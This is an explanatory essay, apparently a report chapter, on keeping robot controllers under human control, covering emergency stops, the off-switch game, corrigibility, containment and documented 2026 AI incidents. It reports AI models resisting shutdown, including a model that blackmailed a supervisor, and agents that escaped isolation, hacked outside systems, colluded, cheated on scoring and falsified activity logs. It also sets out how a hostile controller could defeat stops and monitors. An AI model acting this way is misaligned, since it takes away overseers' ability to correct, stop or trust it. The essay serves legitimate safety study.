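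People can trust these proofs without trusting Claude because, as Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, a small, verified program checks every step. If the AI writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the AI tries again. Proof is therefore one of the few kinds of work that people can safely accept from an AI whose aims they doubt, as long as they know exactly what it has proved.

Claude's proofs were fairly narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that each of 239 test programs built on the libraries exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input below 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a model of one type of processor and of Linux. A library that calculates the wrong answer without crashing could pass.

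In robots, easily produced proofs would be most useful for the software around the controller. A verified kernel could keep the controller from changing the stopping function even if both ran on the same computer. Verified communication software could reject any command without a valid signature. Such proofs would make common-cause failures less likely. They would also remove the software flaws that a hostile controller would probably look for first.

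Proofs that are easy to produce still need specifications. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Keles, in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), is optimistic about the technology but warns that verified systems can still have bugs. If an AI also writes the specification, people need to read it carefully, because a checker will accept a valid proof of a useless statement such as "the robot stops eventually", which could pass for a safety guarantee in a document thousands of pages long.

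### Could anyone specify "no takeover"?

Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". TLA+ is a language for specifying systems. It represents each possible course of events as a sequence of states, and engineers can use it to require that something is always true or eventually true. For example, they could specify that a robot always stops after someone presses the button. The robots in the port city would still meet that specification while they stood in the doorways.

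A better specification would say that people can always regain control. This is a statement about what people could do, and "always" and "eventually" describe only what does happen in each course of events. Logicians have developed richer notations that treat a system as a game between players. In one of them, the specification might be

G ⟨⟨people⟩⟩ F control,

which means that at every moment people have a strategy that eventually gives them control, whatever the machines do.

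The formula is short, but nobody knows how to define its terms. If "control" means that people hold legal authority, a council has control even when the robots ignore its orders. If it means that people can switch the robots off, a city has control even if it would starve within a week of doing so. If it means that people do not depend on machines, most cities already lack it. The designers would also need a list of every move open to each side. The rules of chess provide such a list, but a city has no equivalent, and machines there might forge an order, hire a guard or persuade a voter. A proof would not protect people from a move that the list omitted.

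The narrow limits that could stand in for a ban on takeovers are easier to specify:

- A software update requires the keys of two different people.
- A robot stops within ten seconds after its permit to operate expires.
- No server can command more than 500 robots.

With enough work, engineers could prove each of these three properties for software running on hardware that behaves as the model assumes. They have no proof that the three together prevent a takeover. Two servers with 500 robots each could still cooperate, and a controller could still deceive both people who hold the keys.

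## Can a robot always be switched off?

If a controller found a way around all these limits, people could still try to switch the robot off. But the usual emergency stop is suited to machines that are safe without power, unlike a walking humanoid, and to controllers that have no reason to interfere with it.

### How does an emergency stop work?

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them, and wenglor's *Stop Category* identifies which ones engineers may use when there is danger.

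| Category | Power to the motors | How the machine stops | Allowed in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Uncontrolled: brakes and friction stop it | Yes |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | Controlled: the motors slow it down | Yes |
| 2 | Stays on | Controlled: the motors stop it and hold it still | No |

Category 2 suits routine interruptions. The US workplace safety agency OSHA explains that a robot can wait in this state while a worker is nearby and then resume without anyone pressing a restart button. Because the motors still have power, a safety function has to monitor the robot for movement and stop it immediately if it detects any.

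In a typical emergency stop, current flows through the button to a pair of relays, which are switches that stay closed only while they receive current. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, so the relays open and the motors lose power. A cut wire has the same effect, so the design is fail-safe. The second relay cuts the power if the first has welded shut.

This circuit bypasses the controller, so the controller cannot send a command that keeps the power on. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, the company's rules for its own sites, requires an independent emergency stop on every robot system. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* describes stop signals that arrive through dedicated safety inputs or safety protocols. If a button just sends a message to the program that runs the robot, the stop works only if that program responds properly.

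Some robots stop unless they keep receiving permission to move. A worker who programs an industrial arm from inside its fence holds a switch with three positions, and the arm can move only while the worker keeps the switch in the middle one. Letting go of the switch or clenching it in fright stops the arm.

A radio or network link can do the same job from a distance. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes such a system for the company's robot dog, Spot, in which one or more outside computers regularly check in with the robot. According to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, the motors lose power if one of these computers fails to check in or withdraws its permission.

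The designer has to choose how long the robot waits for a missing message. At 1.5 m/s, a robot that waits three seconds travels 4.5 metres before it starts to stop. A shorter wait reduces this distance but halts the robot whenever the wireless link drops for a moment. Such interruptions are annoying, and since version 3.3 of Spot's software, customers have been able to run the robot without the service.

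For a takeover, it matters more who sends the messages. If they come from the server that runs the controller, the controller can keep sending them. If they come from a separate transmitter that only people can operate, unplugging it stops every robot that depends on it, including those nobody can reach. One person could have stopped the whole fleet in the imagined port city this way, though the stopped robots would still have been standing in the doorways.

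### Why can't a humanoid simply lose power?

Barez argues that robots need a physical emergency brake that works when their AI fails. This is sound advice for an arm bolted to the floor. But a study group of the engineering association IEEE (2025) points out that a two-legged robot is not necessarily safe even with every joint braked and the power off, because it can topple while its joints are locked.

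A fall can be dangerous. A 68 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres as it topples releases 68 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 530 joules, as much as a 5 kg weight dropped from almost 11 metres. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, by the technology chief of a company that sells robot safety systems, warns that a category 0 stop leaves a walking humanoid unable to catch itself. The fall may be worse than the danger that made someone press the button.

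Makers of legged robots therefore offer gentler stops. Spot has one setting that cuts the power at once and another that makes it try to stop and sit down first. The emergency button on Rainbow Robotics' legged robot RBQ puts every joint into "high damping", which makes it resist movement but stop responding to commands. The company tells users to allow about a metre for safety stops on flat ground, and more on slopes.

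Humanoids are harder to stop because the right movement depends on what the robot is doing. In Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens ask from which states a humanoid can stop safely. Their emergency program tries to bring the robot to a stable standing pose with both feet on the ground. For a state x, they define

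V(x) is the probability that the robot reaches this pose within a time limit without falling, hitting anything it must not hit, or bending a joint too far.

A state counts as stoppable if V(x) meets a threshold, such as 95%. Nobody can calculate V exactly for a machine with so many joints, so the team trained a neural network to estimate it. They recorded states from a real robot, started a simulation from each, ran the emergency program and noted whether it succeeded. Most stops succeeded, so in later rounds the team concentrated on the kinds of states where the network had made its largest errors, mostly near the boundary between success and failure.

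The team then ran the network on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. The network predicts whether a stop will work, and it can also trigger one before the robot enters a state from which it could no longer stop safely. A higher threshold makes the robot safer but interrupts its work more often. The estimates apply only to a known task and environment, so a general-purpose humanoid would need many more.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a system that combines two estimates of whether a safe stop is possible. If both are favourable, a learned program stops the robot. Otherwise, the system damps the joints and lets the robot fall.

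### What does the gentler stop cost?

A robot arm's emergency stop needs a button, some wire and two relays, whereas a humanoid's needs working sensors, balance software, motors and enough charge in the battery. IEEE's study group concludes that balance control becomes part of the safety system. The rate of dangerous failures per hour is a poor measure of balance control, because whether a robot regains its balance depends on its posture, the floor and what bumps into it. A success rate would be a better measure, but in 2025 there was no standard test for it.

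Emergency stops can cause many falls in a large fleet even if they rarely fail. If 1,000 humanoids each make one emergency stop a week and 99% of those stops end without a fall, about ten robots fall every week.

Engineers are still working on basic safety measures, and ISO has not finished its standard for self-balancing robots. In 2025 Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said at a trade fair that the industry did not even have the "easy big red button" that stops a robot (Tech Briefs, 2025).

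A hostile controller could also attack the software in the emergency stop. Designers can run the emergency program on a separate computer that the controller cannot change, but the controller still controls the robot's posture until someone presses the button. It could keep the robot leaning over a patient or holding a heavy load above a worker, so that people would hesitate to press the button. An independent monitor like Sun and colleagues' could stop the robot before it reached such a position, if the designers had foreseen that kind of position.

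*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) argues that stopping an industrial robot partway through any physical action can create a new danger. It recommends that engineers agree in advance how a robot should end each task when it loses permission to continue, then withdraw permission at random moments to check that the robot does what they agreed.

Adding a hardware timer is a simple way to limit how much people have to trust the software. When someone presses the button, the timer gives the emergency program a few seconds to make the robot stand still or sit down, then cuts the power whatever the program has done. If the program fails, or the controller has tampered with it, the robot falls. The fall may injure someone, so engineers who only want to prevent injuries might leave the timer out. The timer is still well worth having to prevent a takeover, because a humanoid without power cannot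 help to control a city.

### When does a robot have reason to leave the switch alone?

Hardware can make a switch difficult to disable. Researchers have also looked for controllers that would have no reason to disable it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that is trying to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. The robot has an action in mind and three choices:

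- It can act at once, bypassing the human.
- It can announce the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which value is correct.

| Robot's choice | Expected value if the human never errs | Expected value if the human errs 10% of the time |
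|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | −2 |
| Wait for the human | 6 | 4.6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a robot's action has a 60% chance of being good, worth 10, and a 40% chance of being bad, worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the robot waits for a human who never makes mistakes, the human allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human decides wrongly 10% of the time, the human blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6. Waiting remains the best choice until the human is wrong about 43% of the time, when its value falls to 0, the same as not acting.

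Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general result for a human who never errs. If U is the value of the action to the human, waiting beats the robot's next-best choice by

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}.

The first term is the good the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting without permission. Here they are 6 and 8, so Δ = 6. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot leaves the switch alone because it can learn something useful from the human's decision.

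This reason disappears if the robot is certain. A robot that is sure the action is worth +10 expects 10 from acting and, if the human errs 10% of the time, only 9 from waiting. With the same values and the same human, acting is already the better choice once the robot is about 95% sure that the action is good.

Sometimes a robot should ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to let the child switch the car off. But a robot makes this decision based on its beliefs, so it would also ignore the switch if it wrongly regarded adults as toddlers or was wrongly certain about its task.

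The human's decision must also depend on whether the action is good. If people switched the robot off at random half the time, their decision would give it no information about the action. Waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, so the robot would do better to switch itself off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

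The off-switch game gives designers a sensible aim, to build a controller that is uncertain about what people want and treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence. Russell, who helped devise the game, considers it bad engineering to give a machine a fixed objective instead. But the game assumes that the robot's objective is already to do what is best for the human. If a controller's only objective is to maximise deliveries, someone reaching for the switch gives it no information relevant to that objective. Designers also cannot write uncertainty directly into a large neural network, so they have to train for it and then test whether the training worked.

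### Can designers make a robot accept correction?

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues described a broader aim, which they called corrigibility. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four conditions. A corrigible system:

- tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- does not manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break; and
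- preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

Designers can try to meet the first condition by rewarding the robot for being switched off. Suppose a robot expects 100 points for finishing its work. If it gets 90 for being switched off, it has a reason to resist being switched off. If it gets 110, it has a reason to press the off button itself or frighten someone into pressing it. At exactly 100, it has no reason to do any of these things, but it also has no reason to repair a broken button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that this indifference was the best result Soares and colleagues could achieve.

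The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed in 2024 that the difficulty is general. Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it or make it less likely that anyone will press it. If the agent prefers the outcome it expects without a shutdown, it will try to prevent one, like the robot with a year-long task that did better by disabling its switch. If it prefers the outcome it expects after a shutdown, it will try to cause one.

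The most disputed of the theorem's six assumptions is that the agent's preferences depend only on results, not on whether it has tampered with the button. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an agent to have a preference against tampering.

Thornley proposes building agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. A warehouse robot of this kind would prefer to deliver 60 boxes in an hour rather than 50. But it would have no preference between working for an hour and working for a day, so it would gain nothing by postponing a shutdown.

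Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained simple software agents in this way. As Thorstad describes, the agents moved around a small grid collecting coins, and they could make the game longer by stepping on a button. The researchers wanted an agent to collect as many coins as possible in a game of any given length but to choose the length at random. They measured the randomness as

neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length).

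With two possible game lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time gets the maximum neutrality score of 1. An agent that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47. The trained agents came close to the best possible results for both coins and neutrality.

Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game 100. An ordinary agent always chooses the long game and gets 100 coins. A neutral agent chooses each game half the time and gets 50.5 on average, yet it gets the maximum score on the researchers' measure of usefulness because it does as well as possible in each game. Adding coins to the long game increases the loss without limit.

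This drawback may be smaller for robots than for the agents in the game, because a warehouse manager can decide how long a robot works instead of leaving that decision to the robot. The more important question is whether the training would carry over from a small grid to a controller that can predict what the button does.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about dangerous cases from the theorem. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something revolting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A robot may likewise prefer to keep working but stop when a person asks. An urgent request is also evidence that carrying on would have terrible results. Anyone who concludes that the robot would resist even then has to show that it would care very little about what people want.

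Thorstad raises a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any set of goals that fits the robot's behaviour during training. In a new situation, a robot may be able to shut down or to reach any of nine other states that it can keep returning to. If it values the distant future highly and is equally likely to favour any of the ten options, the chance that it favours shutdown is only one in ten. Thorstad replies that real models generalise from what they have learned. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one before.

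These are good objections to the claim that capable machines will almost certainly resist being switched off, but they do not show that a particular controller will comply. The port city's robots might stop when asked, but the city would want stronger evidence of this than a comparison with a dog.

### What have experiments found?

In the largest study that Thorstad discusses, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it got around the shutdown and went on to answer more problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so in 88% to 95% of runs. The researchers report rates of up to 97% for some models.

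Instructions made a large difference. When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to accept the shutdown even if this interrupted its task, and in 2% when told that this instruction took priority over every other.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, from February 2026, extended the test to a physical robot. A language model saw through a robot dog's camera and sent it movement commands. Its task was to patrol a room with a large red shutdown button. Pressing the button would shut the robot down at its next action. In some trials, the model saw a person press the button and then interfered with the software that carried out the shutdown.

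This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten trials, the true rate for the real robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the resistance in simulation but did not eliminate it.

These results do not show that the models wanted to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that the instructions were ambiguous. The company's researchers recreated the maths test for their own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and varied the instructions. They ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight to the step that triggered the shutdown.

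| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow it | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing it matters more than the task | 100% |
| Same statement, plus a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task was finished | 100% |

The strict measure also counted attempts to save work or submit answers early as non-compliance, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Its written reasoning showed that it was trying to finish the maths. In a third of the runs where it did not comply, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. The researchers concluded that the test offers little evidence of a survival drive, though they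 did not rule one out.

A participant in a one-week project organised by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated the comparison with o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions, compared with 23.4% in the original study. It never resisted in 100 runs with instructions based on Google DeepMind's. According to the project report, models in the original study resisted more often when the instruction to allow a shutdown was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. This is a problem for robot makers, who would naturally put such a rule in the system prompt.

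A critic who replied to Google DeepMind's post accepted the results but not the explanation. The critic thinks the models recognised that avoiding a shutdown would help them finish the task, but gave more weight to clear instructions. The critic expects this reasoning to become stronger as companies train models on longer tasks, and doubts that developers can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers answered that the models were reasoning only about the immediate task, which is different from a general tendency to preserve themselves.

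The distinction matters for predicting what future models will do, but less for designing a robot today. A robot with a year-long task could resist being switched off without a survival drive, and people often give unclear instructions. An emergency stop has to work in those cases too.

A model that complies with shutdown orders in all 1,000 runs of a test could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%. If a million robots each received one shutdown order a year, that rate would mean about 3,000 refusals annually. Robots that share a model might also all refuse in the same circumstances.

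Thorstad is right that these experiments are weak evidence about catastrophes, since no model had to choose between shutting down and causing serious harm. The models also date from 2025, and their makers have since released more capable ones. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test in the summer of 2026 were newer, but they were bypassing limits on what they could reach, which is different from resisting shutdown. The experiments do establish that a model can interfere with its own shutdown without being trained to, which is enough reason not to let a robot's stop mechanism depend on the controller's cooperation.

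### What does a switch beyond the controller's reach protect against?

The robot dog's button worked through software that the language model could change. A button wired directly to the motors' power supply would have stopped the dog whatever the model did to that software. Suitable parts are already on sale, such as a separate unit from Husarion that can stop a mobile robot's movement or turn off all its power, depending on how the owner sets it up.

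A robot with arms could also stand between a person and the button, lock a door or hold the person back. A button on the robot's back is therefore useful in an accident but not against a controller that acts to prevent shutdown. A transmitter in another building is better, especially if the robot stops when it loses the signal, because blocking the radio or damaging its own receiver would then stop the robot too.

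A working off switch doesn't help if the person decides not to press it. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 had access to fictional company emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Better wiring would have made no difference, because the model tried to influence the supervisor rather than disable the switch.

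A controller could also give honest-sounding reasons not to switch robots off, for instance that stopping a hospital's robots would endanger patients. Sometimes this would be true, which makes it harder for an operator to know when to ignore it. Hospitals can prepare by regularly stopping their robots and practising working without them, so that the decision is less frightening in an emergency. They can also let any of several people switch the robots off independently, since a controller would then have to dissuade all of them.

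A robot that conceals its intentions is harder to stop, because people switch off a robot only when they see a reason to. If the port city's controller had spent years delivering goods on time, nobody would have pressed the button before the night it blocked the doors. A permit that expires every day stops the robot unless an operator renews it, but an operator who sees nothing wrong will renew it.

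A switch on a robot stops only that robot. If the controller runs on a distant server, it can keep operating the others. A transmitter for the whole fleet stops all of its robots, but the controller can still send messages, hire people or direct machines from another maker. If it has copied itself to other servers, switching off the first one will not stop it. People would have to find and halt every running copy.

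## Can a capable machine be contained?

Containment means limiting what a system can reach, physically or over networks. As long as those limits hold, containment works whatever the system's aims are. Preventing a controller from spreading would be easier than tracking down its copies afterwards.

### How do engineers limit a robot's reach?

The fence around a factory arm is the oldest kind of containment. It works whatever software the arm runs, as long as the arm is bolted down and too weak to break the fence. A mobile robot may instead have a geofence, a boundary defined only by coordinates on a map. A program compares the robot's position with the map and stops or turns the robot at the boundary. The geofence fails if the position is wrong or if someone changes the map. The manufacturer can also remove it, as the drone maker DJI did in January 2025 when it replaced its no-fly zones in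 the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss.

Designers can also limit force and energy. Suppose a delivery robot uses 200 watts on average and travels at 1.5 m/s. A 1,000 watt-hour battery lets it run for five hours and travel 27 km, while a 100 watt-hour battery limits it to half an hour and 2.7 km, even if its controller ignores every boundary. If all the chargers are behind a locked gate, the robot cannot go farther unless a person or another robot brings it a battery.

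A robot without a network connection cannot receive commands from a distant server or send its software elsewhere. Designers can also restrict its tools. A software agent's tools are the functions it may use, such as sending email or placing orders, and a robot's tools also include its hands. For example, a robot whose gripper cannot turn a door handle cannot leave a closed room.

| Limit | What it prevents | What the owner gives up |
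|---|---|---|
| Fence | Leaving the area | Work among people or in several buildings |
| Geofence | Leaving the area, if the map and position are right | Trips across the boundary |
| Weak motors | Crushing people, forcing doors | Lifting patients or heavy boxes |
| Small battery | Travelling far from a charger | Long shifts |
| No network | Remote orders, copying of software | Remote help, quick updates, large models in data centres |
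| Few tools | Ordering goods, changing records | Errands that need those tools |

Limiting what a robot can do makes it less useful, and how much less depends on its job. An arm that stacks boxes needs neither legs nor the internet, so it loses almost nothing by being contained. A household humanoid sells because it can go anywhere in the home, handle anything and look things up, so its maker can't limit it much without making it harder to sell. In the imagined port city, a fence around the docks would have kept the robots away from the substations, but the city would then have had to pay electricians to service the substations.

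### Can a machine get out by talking?

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested confining machines more intelligent than people so that people could study and use their output safely. Bostrom later discussed an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. In 2012 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treated confinement as a computer security problem. Security researchers had worked on a version of this problem since 1973, when Butler Lampson asked how to stop a program from leaking its users' data. A program can leak data through channels not meant for communication, for example by making the computer run faster and slower in a pattern that another program can detect.

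In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls confinement "boxing" and lists it with three other ways to limit what an AI can do. The other three are making the AI depend on rewards that people control, running it on inferior hardware or data, and setting tripwires that shut it down when it does something dangerous. He finds weaknesses in all four. For instance, an AI might not trust people to deliver the reward. A boxed AI might send radio signals by switching its own circuits in a pattern, so Bostrom suggests surrounding it with metal mesh.

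The mesh doesn't stop the AI from influencing the world through people who read its answers and act on them. It might also persuade them to let it out. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an AI safety institute, played a confined AI in private text conversations with volunteers who had to keep it locked in. The first two volunteers both agreed to release it. Two conversations between people are weak evidence about machines, and Yudkowsky never published them. But the blackmail attempt in Anthropic's 2025 experiment also relied only on words.

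Shorter answers leave less room for persuasion. An AI that may answer only yes or no 20 times can send one of about a million (2²⁰) messages, too few for a long argument. Yet one false "yes" can do serious harm if the question is whether a drug is safe. Short answers are also no use to someone who wants the AI to design the drug.

Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox concluded in 2012 that people could not rely on constraining the behaviour of a superhuman machine. They called for a new kind of "safety engineering" that would give machines human-friendly values and prove that the machines keep them. Nobody has managed this, so containment remains useful while people test a system whose values they do not know.

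The objection about persuasion is weaker for some robots than for a chatbot, since a warehouse arm with no speaker or screen has almost no way to persuade anyone. It still applies to a care robot, which could ask a patient for a favour even from behind a fence. Such a robot talks to patients all day and may be the only company some of them have.

### Is there a perfect test for harmful programs?

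Instead of confining a machine, people could try to predict what its program will do and run it only if it is harmless. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no such test can work for every program, even given an exact definition of harm. The paper calls a machine "containable" if some procedure stops it from acting whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise.

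The proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. This can be hard even for a short program. For example, a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop only if such a number exists, and mathematicians have not settled whether one does since the question was first raised in 1742.

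Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no test can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A modern version of the argument starts by assuming that a perfect test exists. Someone could then write a program that applies the test to itself and does the opposite of what the test predicts. The program would run forever if the test predicted that it would stop, and stop if the test predicted that it would run forever. The test would be wrong about this program, so it could not be perfect.

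Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would also be a perfect test for halting:

1. Suppose that Harm(R, D) always reports correctly whether program R will harm people when it receives input D.
2. Take any program T with any input I. The aim is to find out whether T stops.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions. It first runs T on I inside the computer and then harms someone. In a robot, the second instruction could swing an arm at the nearest person.
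4. T only calculates, so it hurts nobody while it runs. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to the second instruction and harms someone. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far.
5. Apply the harm test to HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that T runs forever.
6. The harm test has now solved the halting problem for an arbitrary program, which Turing proved impossible. A perfect harm test therefore cannot exist.

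The paper then assumes that a superintelligent machine could run any program, including HaltHarm, and concludes that nobody can compute whether to let it act.

### What does the theorem leave open?

The fourth step depends on containment. T is harmless because it runs in a computer that cannot affect anything outside, which is what Drexler and Bostrom wanted for a powerful AI. The theorem is about predicting what a program will do and does not show that a machine can escape physical confinement. A sealed computer with no output fails the paper's definition of containment only because it also blocks harmless actions.

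The theorem also covers all possible programs, whereas a robot maker can choose which ones to run. It can use a checker that returns "proved safe", "proved harmful" or "don't know", and reject every program not proved safe. The hardware that requires a proof before a drone can fly works this way. The checker would return "don't know" for HaltHarm for many choices of T, so the robot would not run it. The maker would also reject some harmless programs, but it does not need them all.

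Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they consider the restrictions too severe for a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, because it has to be able to run any program and take in information about the whole world.

A general program can still have a restricted output. For example, a verified safety filter can cap every speed command at 0.25 m/s, even if nobody can predict what the controller will calculate. The theorem does not rule out such limits, though slow robots could still block doorways.

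The paper illustrates how hard prediction is in practice with "busy beavers", the programs of a given size, in a very simple language, that write the most marks before they stop. For programs with five internal states, the record holder stops after 47,176,870 steps. When the paper appeared, nobody had proved whether about 40 other five-state programs ever stop. Although there is no general method for answering such questions, an online group of amateurs and professionals worked through the remaining cases one at a time and in 2024 settled them all with a computer-checked proof.

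Real computers, unlike Turing's, have limited memory. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so a program that receives no new input must stop within 2ⁿ steps or repeat itself forever. In principle, anyone could find out which by waiting. But a single kilobyte has 8,192 bits and about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, so the wait would be far longer than the age of the universe.

Time limits are more helpful. Engineers can simulate the next ten seconds of a controller's work and always get an answer, but its accuracy depends on how well the simulator matches the room.

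### Must a safe machine be less capable than people?

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a related result about machines that answer questions. A machine may solve a problem or reply "don't know", and the authors define three properties:

- It is *safe* if it never gives a false answer.
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
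- It is an *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no machine can have all three. The simplest version of their proof uses Turing's trick. Given a machine A, they write a program G that queries A about whether G always stops. G runs forever if A's answer is yes and stops at once if A gives any other answer.

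If A answered yes, it would be wrong, so a safe machine never gives that answer. G therefore always stops. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and prove that G stops, but A can never answer that it does. So people can solve a problem that A cannot, which means A is not an AGI.

The mathematics is sound, but the definitions differ greatly from ordinary use. "Safe" means truthful, so a robot that answered every question correctly would count as safe even if it crushed someone's hand, and a harmless robot that got one sum wrong would count as unsafe. The definition of AGI is equally strict. A machine that ran every factory and laboratory better than people would not qualify if it could not answer one puzzle about itself. People have the same weakness. Nobody can truthfully answer yes or no to the question "Will you answer no to this question?", though anyone else can see the right answer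 once that person has replied.

Panigrahy and Sharan say that more relaxed definitions may be good enough in practice. They also prove a similar limit for machines that give probabilities instead of definite answers, where safety means the probabilities are about right. For robots, the main consequence is that an automatic checker that never approves a bad program will sometimes reject a good one, even one that people could prove to be good. These rejections make the checker less convenient but don't make it less safe.

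### What happened when companies tried containment in 2026?

The containment failures of 2026 had little to do with undecidable problems. In July, some of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examined the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

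The agents mainly seem to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they began to look for ways to cheat. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. METR also found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the activity records it examined, which matters because investigators use those records to find out what happened. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full hacking ability, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

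Some of Anthropic's hacking tests were not contained from the start. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during these tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records. It did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. A search of about 481 million records then found no others as serious.

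Claude also overstepped during ordinary tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude could not finish its task as instructed and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the practical effects minimal but switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could check its security and monitoring.

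OpenAI first responded to the July attack by slowing down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, along with stronger isolation and much wider monitoring. The company says the new security caused great cost and delays. Monitoring alone takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the models' own work. Under the new rules, staff should pause the activity if they receive an alert about a likely serious breach and cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

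*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent in training got online again a month later, on 20 September, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The training run had a tripwire of the kind Bostrom described, which detected the breach but failed to stop the run automatically. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

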